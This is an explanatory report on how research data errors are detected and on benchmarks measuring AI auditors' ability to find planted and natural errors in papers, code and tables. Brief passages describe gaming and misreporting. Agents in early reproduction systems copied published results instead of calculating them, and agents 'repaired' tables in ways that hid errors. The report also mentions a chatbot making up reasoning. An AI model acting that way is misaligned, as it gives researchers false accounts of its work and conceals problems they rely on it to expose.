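The same error can belong to different grades depending on whether the task is to notice it, confirm it or find its cause. Uzbekistan's apparent economic collapse in 2000 was visible in the files as a very strange number. Economies do sometimes collapse, so deciding that the number was false took some knowledge of Uzbekistan or a look at the World Bank's figures. Finding the cause required going back to the United Nations reports.

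Authors can also make an error easier or harder to catch by what they post. If Heyes and Saberian's source had included a column for how each case ended, the withdrawals would have been visible in the files. An author who posts only the finished dataset, as many did in the mass reproduction, can make an easily caught error impossible to catch.

### Tests for each kind of error

An audit agent can do much of this checking with a few lines of code, but each test catches only certain errors.

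| Error | Test that can expose it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or mixed units | Smallest and largest values, averages by source | Values that are plausible in either unit, with no record of their source |
| Wrong time zone | Daily cycle in the raw data | Data already averaged by day |
| Duplicated or lost records in a join | Unique keys, row counts before and after | A one-to-one match with the wrong record |
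| Match with the wrong place | Distance between the matched places | Two places close together |
| Missing years or groups | Counts by year and group | Gaps spread thinly across the data |
| Two sources that don't fit together | Jumps where one source gives way to the other | A small mismatch that looks like real change |
| One faulty country, court or hospital | Leaving out one at a time | A fault that affects all of them |
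| Wrong kind of case included | Comparison with official totals | Cases for which no totals exist |

Range checks take the least effort. The formula for a calculated variable, such as a cosine, often limits the values it can take. Measured values are harder to check, as with the mother's weight of 150. But if mothers at one hospital weigh on average 2.2 times as much as mothers at the other hospitals, that hospital is almost certainly recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

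A time-zone error shows up in the daily pattern of the data. On land, the warmest time of day is usually mid-afternoon. If an auditor averages New York's temperatures by recorded hour and they peak at 20:00, the clock is probably in GMT, because 20:00 GMT is 3 p.m. in New York in winter. Comparing cities strengthens the evidence, because New York and Los Angeles should both peak in mid-afternoon on local clocks, but on GMT Los Angeles peaks about three hours later. An auditor can't run this test once an analyst has reduced the hourly readings to one average per day, because the daily pattern is gone and a night-time average looks like an ordinary temperature.

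Before a join, the auditor counts how often each key occurs in the table where it should occur only once, such as the table with one weather reading per hospital and date. After the join, the number of rows should be the same as before, and the auditor should list any records that found no match. In the study of babies, these checks would catch the duplicated temperature readings and the babies lost from "St. Mary's".

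Checking for unique keys and the correct row count would not necessarily have caught the Arlington error. Both checks could pass if each Virginia case received exactly one weather reading, even if that reading came from Texas. The auditor needs a second piece of information about each place, such as its state or coordinates, to compare across the match. Measuring the distance from each court to its weather station would have exposed the error, especially since Heyes and Saberian had described their stations as lying within 20 miles.

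Researchers should count observations at each stage from the raw file to the regression. Statistical software commonly drops any row with a missing value, and often the only sign is a smaller number of observations in the output. A count by year at each stage would have shown that adding carbon monoxide to the analysis removed all the observations from 2001. Comparing the total with an outside figure is a stronger check because it can reveal cases that should never have been included.

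Leaving out one unit at a time takes more computing, because the auditor has to rerun the analysis for every country or court, but it takes little thought. It identifies influential units, whose data may be correct. About a quarter of the asylum cases were heard in New York City, so leaving New York out could change the result considerably even if its data were flawless. The method would have missed the time-zone error, because whichever court the auditor left out, the weather data for the others would still have been in GMT. It can also miss errors in two countries if either country's errors are enough to sustain the result when the other country is left out.

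## How many planted errors AI auditors find

An agent that can count rows or average temperatures by hour may still not think to do so. Testers can measure this by planting errors in papers, research records or data tables and seeing which ones an auditor reports. For papers, the best scores rose from about 30 percent to 99 percent in a year and a half. The evidence on data tables is older and much less encouraging.

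### Economics papers with one known error

The steep rise comes from results on CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), the benchmark that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built for policy research. Each test paper contains a known error of a type listed in their catalogue, which had reached version 0.92 by September 2026. They tested 80 configurations, each a model with particular settings and supporting software.

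| Period | Best recall | Errors missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, first "reasoning" models | about 30% | about 70 |
| February 2026 | about 83% | about 17 |
| July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% | 1 |

OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol missed about one seventeenth as many errors as the best models from five months earlier. Results from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what AI can do now.

The 99 percent figure applies to papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also ran 18 configurations on papers with two errors, and the chance of finding each error fell. Even if it had stayed at 99 percent, an auditor that finds each error independently would find both errors in 98 percent of two-error papers and all ten in about 90 percent of ten-error papers. An auditor might stop looking once it has found one serious problem, or one error might hide another. In the study of babies, an auditor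 that traces an average weight of 4.7 kilograms to a missing conversion from pounds may never check why the table has twice as many rows as there were births.

Papers with exactly one error may be unusual. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article in *The Economist* about an AI verifier that the Zurich pair ran on their 1,000 AI-written papers. The verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them, though these counts include any false alarms it raised. *The Economist* also had a research-verification firm, Refine, check 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, using several AI models and a brief human review for serious errors. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, although only one paper in ten had a grave one. If these counts are even roughly right, recall on papers with several errors is more useful than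 CRED's headline score, which makes the auditors look better.

### Running the same audit twice

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested ten configurations for repeatability. Average recall doesn't show whether an auditor misses the same errors each time. Suppose an auditor finds 90 of 100 planted errors. A second run will find nothing new if the auditor always misses the same ten, but will bring the total to about 99 if it misses a random ten each time. Knowing which kind of auditor they have helps editors decide whether to pay for a second run.

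The repeat runs do not yet cover all of the newest models, and neither do the two-error papers, so CRED's 99 percent is one system's score under the easiest of CRED's conditions. The auditors' confidence scores are also poorly calibrated, so an editor with enough people to read 50 of 1,000 papers cannot rely on those scores to choose the 50.

### What an audit costs

The lowest price of an audit with 50 percent recall fell by a factor of about 90 in the year before the September 2026 report. For 20 percent recall, it fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months. These are prices for poor audits, since an auditor with 20 percent recall misses four errors in five, and they don't show how quickly the price of 99 percent recall will fall.

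Poor audits can still be worth combining. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that ensembles, which pool the work of several models, were highly cost-effective even when they consisted mostly of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If three models each independently found half of the errors, together they would find seven eighths. The gain is smaller when the models tend to miss the same errors, and the pooled report also includes the false alarms from each model.

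### False claims about a research record

*DiscoveryAgent* describes an AI research system that records everything it does, including its code, reasoning and intermediate results. Its developers tested whether auditors could use these records to catch false statements in the system's reports. They took 50 claims from a project on classifying variable stars (stars whose brightness changes) and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. For comparison, they ran the same test on two other AI research systems, Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent running in a loop.

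They scored the auditors by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

An auditor with six hits, six false alarms and four misses has an F1 of 12/22, or about 0.55. A perfect auditor scores 1.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol as the auditor, the score on DiscoveryAgent's records was 0.965, equivalent to fewer than two mistakes per 50 claims, counting both misses and false alarms. Two smaller OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, scored slightly lower. All three models did worse on the records of the other two systems. DiscoveryAgent's developers were testing their own product, but they used the same auditing software and the same number of altered claims for all three systems.

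For example, the Kosmos report gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3 percent. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the obvious summary file pointed to another file that contained the correct number. Five of nine noticed that the report gave the rate at which the classifier confused two rare types of star as 34 percent instead of 43 percent. In the coding agent's report, the testers had deleted a warning that the same data had been used both to choose the best model and to measure its performance. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was in the record, scattered across several experiments.

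Repeating the audit is worthwhile for an error that three of six auditors catch. It would probably not help with the deleted warning, which every auditor missed, but a better-organised record might.

When the testers gave GPT-5.6-Sol only the reports, without the records, its F1 fell to 0.27 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.14 for Kosmos and 0.32 for the coding agent. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, with 25 hits, 25 false alarms and no misses. One that found four of the 25 altered claims and raised no false alarms would have scored about 0.27. The model made almost no mistakes when it had the records, which is a strong argument for giving auditors the data and code as well as the paper.

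The high score still reflects a narrower task than finding data errors. The testers changed the report's claims but not the underlying work, so an auditor could find the errors by comparing a sentence with a file. In a published study, most such mistakes would count as transcription errors. This comparison would not reveal a problem if the system had classified the stars using bad data and then reported the results accurately.

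### Eight reviewers with an hour each

The same developers also tested whether audit agents help people. They had DiscoveryAgent write a paper about predicting how mutations affect proteins, then inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the records. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find the errors. All of them had the paper and the code, and four also had the saved records and an audit agent to question.

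| Per reviewer, on average | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's abstract reports a 14-fold improvement, but 0.25 per person means that the four reviewers without an audit agent found one planted error between them. If they had found one more, the improvement would have been sevenfold, so the multiple is close to meaningless. The direction of the result is still believable, since 14 hits against one is a large gap even for eight people.

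It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to the AI. The reviewers who had an audit agent also had records that the others never saw, and some of the planted errors may have been visible only in those records. A third group with the records but no agent would have separated the two effects. Of the 33 findings from the reviewers with agents, 19 matched no planted error, though some of those may have been real, unplanted mistakes.

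One exchange between a reviewer and an agent suggests how the two can work together. The agent claimed that the paper contained a numerical inconsistency. When the reviewer pointed to a figure that suggested otherwise, the agent worked out that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the claim. A reviewer less sure of the subject might have submitted it.

### Clinical papers and human reviewers

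The most direct comparison with people concerns clinical research. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a report on the Russian science news site N+1, describes an October 2026 preprint by a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The team asked 15 language models to review papers containing known methodological errors.

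Some of the papers came from an older study in which 607 human peer reviewers found about 27 percent of the planted errors. The models found between 53 and 99 percent on average, so even the weakest did nearly twice as well as the humans. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 found the most, 99 percent of the serious errors. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94 percent and GPT-6 Luna 86 percent. The models' average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

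Models may have been trained on the older papers, and even on the list of their errors. To reduce that risk, Rust's team added randomised trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the anonymised reviews against a fixed answer key. Using AI judges is less of a worry here than in open-ended grading because they only have to decide whether a review mentions a particular flaw, although one of the two is closely related to the winning model.

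The errors in this test concern methods more than data. Гоменюк mentions biased assignment of patients to treatment groups, how the researchers assessed the effect of the treatment, and ethical approval. A reader can spot such problems in the text of an article, but couldn't tell from it that a hospital's weights were in pounds or that an analyst had matched some patients with the wrong records. Гоменюк adds that a flaw in an article doesn't always mean a flaw in the study, and would treat the models more like a spellchecker than a replacement for reviewers.

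Real reviewers find about a quarter of the planted errors, so an ideal reviewer who finds everything is too strict a standard for judging an AI auditor. Ferman and Finamor's job applicants did even worse with a data error, the 99s that had not been removed. Neither result covers a specialist who spends weeks on one study, as Spamann did with the asylum data, but few published studies get that much scrutiny.

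### Tables without a paper

A paper helps an auditor a great deal because it states what the data should contain. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) tested AI agents without that help in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*. They corrupted three popular tables from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and data-science competitions, and asked the agents to find and fix the errors. The tables covered *Titanic* passengers, meat and fish consumption by country, and hotel bookings.

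Some of the planted errors shifted numbers in part of a table, for instance by adding ten years to people's ages. Others blanked out values under certain conditions, and a third kind replaced categories with ones that didn't fit. An agent could run Python code on the table and submit repaired versions. A fixed machine-learning program then learned from each version and made predictions about clean data that the agent never saw. Good repairs improved these predictions.

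The four models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all far less capable than the models of late 2026. None of them restored the predictions to the level possible with the uncorrupted tables. Two data scientists also spent an hour per table on the same task. The table below compares their results with Gemini's. Bendinelli and colleagues also tested Gemini with ten times the usual allowance of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

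| Table | Rows × columns | Data scientists, one hour | Gemini, 200,000 tokens | Gemini, 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | 408 × 12 | 6.2% | 3.69% | 8.88% |
| Meat consumption | 9,160 × 10 | 2.5% | 1.51% | 1.79% |
| Hotel bookings | 100,000 × 28 | 0% | 0.08% | 1.90% |

The percentages show how much the predictions improved over those from the corrupted table. More tokens helped, and with the larger allowance Gemini beat the data scientists on two of the three tables. Some of that gain may be luck, because the agent could submit many versions and only the best one counted. The largest table was the hardest for both people and models, but size may not be the reason, because its errors also differed from those in the other tables.

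Prediction scores can't show which errors an agent found, so Bendinelli and colleagues read the agents' work. The models usually began sensibly, by printing a few rows, listing the smallest and largest value in each column and counting blanks. They were fairly good at finding a value that conflicted with something else in the same row. Claude, for example, identified fish consumption figures for Afghanistan and Nepal that looked surprisingly high for landlocked countries.

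The models did badly when no single row looked wrong. In the hotel table, the testers had added 10 to the lead time (the number of days between booking and arrival) for every booking in 2016. No model noticed the change, which would turn a lead time of 30 days into an equally ordinary 40.

Yet this error is obvious to anyone who looks at each year separately. A lead time can't be negative, so after the change every 2016 booking has a lead time of at least ten days, as if nobody that year had booked a hotel room for the following week. An agent that checks only the minimum of the whole column will miss this, because same-day bookings from other years make the overall minimum zero. It has to check the minimum for each year.

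### Repairs that hide the damage

An agent that notices an error can still make the data worse. After noticing an error in the fish data, Claude picked six landlocked countries and multiplied any of their figures above 15 by 0.3. This cut a figure of 20 to 6 but left a figure of 14 unchanged. One of the six was Uganda, where a high figure might have been correct because the country shares Lake Victoria, one of the world's largest freshwater fisheries.

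The hotel table is a more worrying case. The testers had blanked out the country for 70 percent of Portuguese guests in 2016 and 2017. The models detected the blanks, but only one run, by GPT-4o, handled them properly. The other runs typically filled them with "Other". Counting guests by country and year would have shown bookings from Portugal, the most common country in the 2015 data, falling sharply just as the blanks appeared.

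After such a repair, the next auditor who counts missing values in the column will find none. The table looks cleaner than before, but most of the Portuguese guests no longer have a specific country recorded. This is a good reason to let an audit agent report errors but not change the data.

Bendinelli and colleagues also gave the models hints about where an error was. The hints generally improved results, though not always, which suggests that knowing where to look was a large part of the difficulty. A study by the economist Alexis Akira Toda, described in the *Economist* passage that Cowen quotes, reached a similar conclusion about papers in economic theory. AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not yet reliably replace human judgement in locating one.

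These table results date from March 2025, around the time the best auditors had about 30 percent recall on CRED. Current models may well look at each year separately without being told to. Their scores on papers are a reason to expect improvement on tables too, but an agent given only a table has to guess what each column is meant to contain, without a paper to explain it.

### What makes a planted error easier to find

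An auditor's score depends on the errors in the test as much as on the auditor's ability. If an auditor finds 99 percent of the errors in a set of test papers, nearly all of those errors must have left traces in the material it received. Very few can have left no trace, like the midwife's 5.7 or the asylum applications that nobody could identify as withdrawn.

Bendinelli and colleagues made it an explicit rule to plant only errors that an agent could detect from statistics, from an understanding of the context, or from both. That is fair to the agents, since they shouldn't be marked down for missing errors nobody could detect. But of the three grades of visibility, these tests cover only errors visible in the files and some that need outside knowledge, such as which countries have a coast. They leave out errors that only independent records can reveal. DiscoveryAgent's report-only test comes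 closest to including them, because removing the records turned easily checked claims into ones that an auditor could at best suspect.

Planting an error can also leave an inconsistency that makes it easier to find. Suppose a tester changes the effect of heat on birth weight in the finished article from 2 grams per degree to 5. An auditor can catch this by comparing the article with the code's output. If the tester instead deletes one hospital's conversion from pounds and reruns the whole analysis, every table, graph and sentence will match the others, and the only contradiction will be with a line in the documentation about that hospital's scales. Natural data errors are usually of this second kind, because researchers make them before they write the article. Most of the errors in DiscoveryAgent's tests were of the first kind.

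Auditors in a test also have good reason to be suspicious. Half of the claims in the star-classification test were false. An auditor that behaved the same way on an ordinary record would have lower precision, because false claims are rarer there.

Planted errors are sometimes harder to find than real ones, though. A planted error that adds ten days to one year's lead times is subtler than real errors such as data showing Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90 percent, or a sample of court cases that skips a whole year. People make mistakes so obvious that a tester would hesitate to plant them for fear of making the test too easy.

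*DiscoveryAgent* gives an example of an error that nobody planted. In a project on immune cells, the system needed to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it put every gene beginning with "CD" in one family. Those letters label molecules on the surface of cells and don't indicate common ancestry. The code ran, and the results followed correctly from the false families. A later audit found the mistake, which had compromised the conclusion of that round of research. Nobody knows how many similar errors remained in the record, because there was no answer key.

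## How AI does on real errors in published studies

Researchers can also test AI auditors on real errors that someone has already found in published studies. The auditors have generally found a smaller share of these than of planted errors, although the tests used models older than the best auditors of late 2026.

### From planted errors to natural ones

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. The best of the 2025 models tested found about 21 percent of the errors. At around that time, the best score on CRED, the benchmark of planted errors in policy research, was about 30 percent. The two benchmarks cover different fields and kinds of error, so this gap is only weak evidence that natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones. The models tested on SPOT also saw only the manuscripts,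 without data or code.

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gave models the code as well as the paper. It includes 92 natural discrepancies between papers and their code, mostly in machine learning, and another 543 that GPT-5 planted by altering real code. The natural ones came from complaints on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and from reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. The best two of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7 percent of the natural discrepancies.

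Baumgärtner and Gurevych left out ordinary bugs and counted only cases where the code does not carry out the method that the paper describes, so many of these are not data errors. Their collection is still useful because it shows how planted and natural errors can differ. The paper describes one procedure and the code runs another in 78 percent of the planted cases, but in only 55 percent of the natural ones. The other 45 percent of natural cases were omissions, in which the code contains an important step that the paper never mentions, or lacks a step that the paper describes. In the study of babies, a script that drops every newborn under 2 kilograms would be an omission if the article mentions no such rule. The models had particular trouble with details missing from the paper, so a test with few omissions will make an auditor look better than it is.

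Omissions are hard for AI to find, even when testers create them deliberately. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several frontier models and two commercial review tools check the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information.

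The best score here is far below CRED's 99 percent, perhaps because each paper contained ten errors on average instead of one. Auditors may therefore do worse on published studies partly because those studies contain more errors and omissions, not because natural errors are subtler. Litvak notes that nobody knows how his mix of errors compares with that in real papers.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych's method also shows that finding an error is much harder than confirming one. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 to check each natural discrepancy before adding it to the collection, and settled disagreements by hand. Gemini could usually confirm a discrepancy that someone had described, but found fewer than half of them on its own.

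### Ten problems in one economics paper

Michael Wiebe's *Can AI do replications?* covers a single paper, Moretti (2021), in much more detail. Enrico Moretti studied whether inventors produce more patents when they work in places with more inventors in the same field. Wiebe had already found ten problems in the paper. For each one, he gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the paper and the code, and asked whether the method was sound and whether the code carried it out correctly. He also ran the review tool refine.ink on a file combining the paper and the code.

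Three of the problems are good examples of how ordinary code can silently damage data.

*Subtracting the wrong row.* One analysis used the change in patenting from one year to the next. The code calculated it by subtracting the previous row from each row, but didn't first sort the data by city. Suppose Austin has 20 patents in 2001 and 25 in 2002, while Boston has 100 and then 110. The true changes are 5 and 10. If the rows are in order of year, the code gives something very different:

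| Row | Patents | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Austin 2001 | 20 | none |
| Boston 2001 | 100 | 80 |
| Austin 2002 | 25 | −75 |
| Boston 2002 | 110 | 85 |

*Skipping years.* Another analysis related an inventor's patents to the size of the cluster in earlier and later years (lags and leads). The code treated the next row as the next year, but inventors appeared in the data only in years when they had patents (an unbalanced panel). For someone with patents in 2001, 2002 and 2005, the code treated 2005 as the year after 2002. When Wiebe corrected this, the sample shrank and the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

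*Merging by row order.* Moretti's code joined tables in which the key was repeated on both sides. The many-to-many merge in Stata, the statistics program he used, pairs the first matching row in one table with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. An ordinary join would produce every possible pair of matching rows. Suppose one table has two patents by "J. Smith" and the other lists that name in Boston and in Austin. If the order of the rows changes between runs, the merge might assign the first patent to Boston on one run and to Austin on the next. Wiebe found that different runs of the cleaning code produced different datasets.

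He graded each answer out of ten:

| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | refine.ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lags and leads skip years | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Study of inventors who move is badly designed and coded | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Differences taken across cities | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Citations transformed and shared out wrongly | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Regression lacks indicators for cluster-size groups | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gaps in the data only partly filled | 7 | 2 | 0 |
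| Cluster size not recalculated for new time periods | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong cluster size, no adjustment for coauthors | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Team size adjusted for twice | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Many-to-many merges | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.8** | **5.9** | **2.3** |

All three tools caught the sorting error, and both GPT models caught the many-to-many merges. An auditor can recognise either mistake from a few lines of code. Refine's average is low partly because it reviews a whole paper at once and isn't designed to check code. In Litvak's test, which used only papers, Refine caught the most errors that no other system found.

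Both GPT models missed an error that required them to connect two files. Moretti wanted to divide the credit for a patent among its inventors. If four people share a patent with 20 citations, each should get 5 citations and a quarter of a patent. The code then divided citations by patents to get citations per patent, and 5 ÷ 0.25 is 20, so every inventor got full credit. The division looks harmless unless the reader checks another cleaning file, which defines the two variables. Wiebe had attached the code files to a shared project for GPT-5.4, so it could probably have opened the right one.

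The GPT models had almost the same average grade, but their grades differed by at least three points on half of the problems. On one problem, for instance, GPT-5.2 flagged that the code added 0.00001 to the number of citations before taking logarithms, and GPT-5.4 did not. Researchers often add a constant because zero has no logarithm, but with a constant this small, the step from zero citations to one counts five times as much as the step from one to ten. In this case, the added constant reversed the sign of the estimate.

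Some of the differences may be due to chance, because GPT-5.2 scored 1 on the missing indicators but had found the same error in earlier runs. Taking the better GPT grade on each problem raises the average to 7.2, so using a second model helps even when it is similar to the first.

These grades may overstate how well the models would do in unaided audits. Wiebe chose the relevant code for each problem, so the models didn't have to work out which analysis to check. His instructions to GPT-5.2 also mentioned unbalanced panels, which hinted at the skipped years. But the hint misled GPT-5.2, which found code that fills in missing years for a different table and wrongly treated it as a fix for this problem.

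In another way, the test was harder than a real audit, because the models could read the code but not run it. An agent could have run the cleaning script twice and compared the results, or listed the gaps between each inventor's years. Wiebe used only one paper and graded the answers himself. He also included no sound analyses, which would have shown whether the models raise false alarms.

A model may also have read about natural errors during training, which is much less likely with planted ones. Wiebe wrote that only he knew the ten problems, but his post links to his own discussion of some of them. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) warns that this contamination also complicates its tests on published theory papers. The risk is smaller for reruns of ordinary studies. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Claude Code could name the title, authors, journal and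 year of only 11.1 percent of papers from their anonymised data and code.

### Researchers with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur and his colleagues avoided contamination by using errors they had found but not yet made public. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some were AI-led. Members of the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

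| Average per team | No AI | With ChatGPT's help | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams with ChatGPT's help, and more than seven times as many as the AI-led teams. A major error was one that could in theory affect the claims being tested, such as a mistake in the main variables.

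The evidence that ChatGPT's help made people worse is weaker than these averages suggest. Some teams found many errors and others found none, which makes the averages unstable. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues also calculated the share of already known errors that each team missed. That share was only 4 percentage points higher for teams with ChatGPT's help than for teams without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 15 points higher for the AI-led teams, which is much harder to explain by chance.

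The results for data errors are also less clear. A separate analysis looked at mistakes in preparing the data, such as bad merges and wrongly defined variables. Teams with ChatGPT's help found almost exactly as many of these mistakes as teams without AI. AI-led teams found about 0.4 fewer per team, but the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's help seems to have hurt teams more in finding errors in the regressions themselves.

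None of the groups did well. On average, teams caught 15 percent of the known errors. The estimates imply that teams without AI caught a little over 20 percent, close to the share that human peer reviewers caught in the test on clinical papers. The teams had only a day, with two other tasks to finish as well, but many journal referees spend no longer on a paper.

The teams used the 2024 versions of ChatGPT, which could run Python, but the studies' code was in Stata or R. Participants in the AI-led teams later described long debugging sessions and said the chatbot made up reasoning. Brodeur's group does not appear to have published a later round with coding agents. The experiment is therefore better evidence about human auditors and 2024 chatbots than about current AI.

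The AI-led teams' 37 percent reproduction rate is out of date. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that a single coding agent had essentially mastered a benchmark of reproduction tasks.

### Why matching the published numbers is not enough

*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) describes a workflow that fully reproduced 237 of 251 political-science papers with usable data and code. The workflow runs all of a study's code and records every regression coefficient. It then rounds each coefficient to the number of decimal places used in the article and checks whether it equals the published value. A paper counts as fully reproducible if every coefficient in its main regression tables has a match.

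A reproduction can match the published numbers even if the code contains an error, such as subtracting Austin's patents from Boston's. Xu and Yang list 15 papers that their workflow could not fully reproduce. In only one did the main problem seem to be that the code ran but gave different numbers from the article. Most of the others had missing or restricted data, or output that the workflow couldn't match to the right table.

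Human teams in the mass reproduction of 110 articles found coding errors in 16 percent of the political-science papers. If the same rate applies to Xu and Yang's sample, about 38 of the 237 fully reproducible papers contain a coding error. Xu and Yang do not claim that these papers are free of coding errors, and they say people are still needed to judge a study's measurements and design.

A workflow that can run a study's code can also run checks on the study. Xu and Yang did this for 92 studies that used instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects without an experiment. One check leaves out one group of observations at a time, the same idea that exposed the faulty figures for Uzbekistan. In a study of vote buying in Colombia, leaving out a single municipality changed the estimate by at most 2 percent in the most stable version of the analysis and by up to 65 percent in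 the least stable, which had 296 observations. Someone would still have to check whether that municipality's data were wrong or merely unusual.

The workflow processed all 92 studies within days. An earlier project by Xu and others took about four years to collect and reanalyse 67 of them by hand.

### Writing the analysis again without the original code

An agent is less likely to repeat a coding error if it never sees the code. It can write its own analysis from the article's description and the original data, and any difference between its results and the published ones may point to an error. An agent that reads "the yearly change in each city's patents" would probably sort the data by city and so get different numbers from Moretti's.

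*Read the Paper, Write the Code* tried this on 48 economics and political-science papers that the Institute for Replication had classified as fully reproducible. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues divided the work into four steps:

1. A language model wrote a description of each paper's methods without any results, blanked out the numbers in its tables and picked out the least processed data available.
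2. An agent received only the description, the data and the empty tables, and wrote a Python script to fill in each table.
3. A program compared the new tables with the published ones, cell by cell.
4. Another agent compared the original code with the new code wherever the results differed noticeably, and looked for the cause.

The agents were not allowed to look up the paper or its code. Kohler and colleagues scanned the files and web addresses each agent had opened, and checked whether it had typed in results instead of calculating them. These precautions were warranted because agents in early versions of the system often copied the published results when they could see them.

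The best system, GPT-5.4 running in an open-source program called OpenCode, got the same sign as the article for 91 percent of the coefficients it produced. The worst system got 78 percent, and guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68 percent. More than 80 percent of the best system's coefficients fell within the published margin of error. But it reproduced only a little over a fifth of the tables almost exactly, with the average cell within about 2 percent of the original.

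Even the best system therefore produced many discrepancies, and an auditor has to work out which ones point to errors in the original study. The fourth step traced more than three quarters of them to a specific source. The most common source was a mismatch between the paper and its code, usually because the paper left something out. The second was agents' own mistakes, which were much less common among the strongest agents. Missing data and faulty descriptions from the first step explained others.

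A paper can omit details even when the study has no errors. One article didn't explain that its data coded Democrats as 200. Claude Code guessed 100 and got the analysis wrong, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode guessed correctly. The article's published numbers may still have been right. An auditor would be more interested in cases where the code contradicts the paper, but the published breakdown groups them with omissions.

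Language models did the tracing too, and some of their verdicts are doubtful. Kohler and colleagues print ten of these verdicts for one table in a political-science paper. Eight give the cause as details missing from the paper. But the explanation for one of those eight is that the agent "does not implement the paper's mediation estimator", which sounds more like the agent's fault.

Results also varied between runs. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the systems three times on 20 papers, more than 80 percent of the tables kept the same grade or moved by only one. But about half of the individual coefficients differed between two runs by more than the margin of error. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an error in the original. A mismatch that recurs in several runs deserves more attention, especially if different models agree on the new number. Even then, the models may be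 making the same mistake. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

Rewriting the code can't reveal every data error. The new analysis starts from the posted data, so it will include the midwife's 5.7 and any mistake the authors made before the earliest file they shared. An agent might also make the same mistake as the authors, such as reading GMT as local time, and then its results would match theirs.

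Comparing numbers can also hide errors. Many of the largest discrepancies in the 48 papers were harmless differences in units. For example, one article reported dollars when the data were in cents. The program could therefore rescale a result that was off by roughly a power of ten, but that would also hide a real error if the authors had mistaken cents for dollars. A mix-up of pounds and kilograms would still show, because the two don't differ by a power of ten.

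Kohler and colleagues measured how well agents recover published results, so their scores don't measure how many errors the method would find. A test on studies like Moretti's, where an expert has already listed the errors, would come closer to measuring that. Results from physics suggest that redoing the work can at least raise many suspicions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational-physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

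Authors can confirm that a suspected error in their paper is real. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes audits at MLSys 2026 in which an agent identified problems, authors repaired or clarified them, and the agent then checked their responses. In an earlier study, authors confirmed discrepancies between their papers and their code. However, authors' replies don't show how many other errors the agent missed.

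## False alarms and the cost of checking them

An AI auditor that catches almost every error can still waste its users' time if it also raises many false alarms, because someone has to check each one. Tests of auditors often don't account for this time. For instance, the system Litvak tested on psychology papers caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but he did not measure how many false alarms it raised.

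### Ten errors among 1,000 items

Suppose a data archive has 1,000 columns, and ten of them are in the wrong unit. An auditor with 99 percent recall finds 9.9 of the ten on average. If its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, it also wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 sound columns. It reports about 59 errors in total, and only 17 percent of them are real.

| Columns that are wrong | False-alarm rate | Real errors reported | False alarms | Precision |
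|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | about 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| 10 | 1% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
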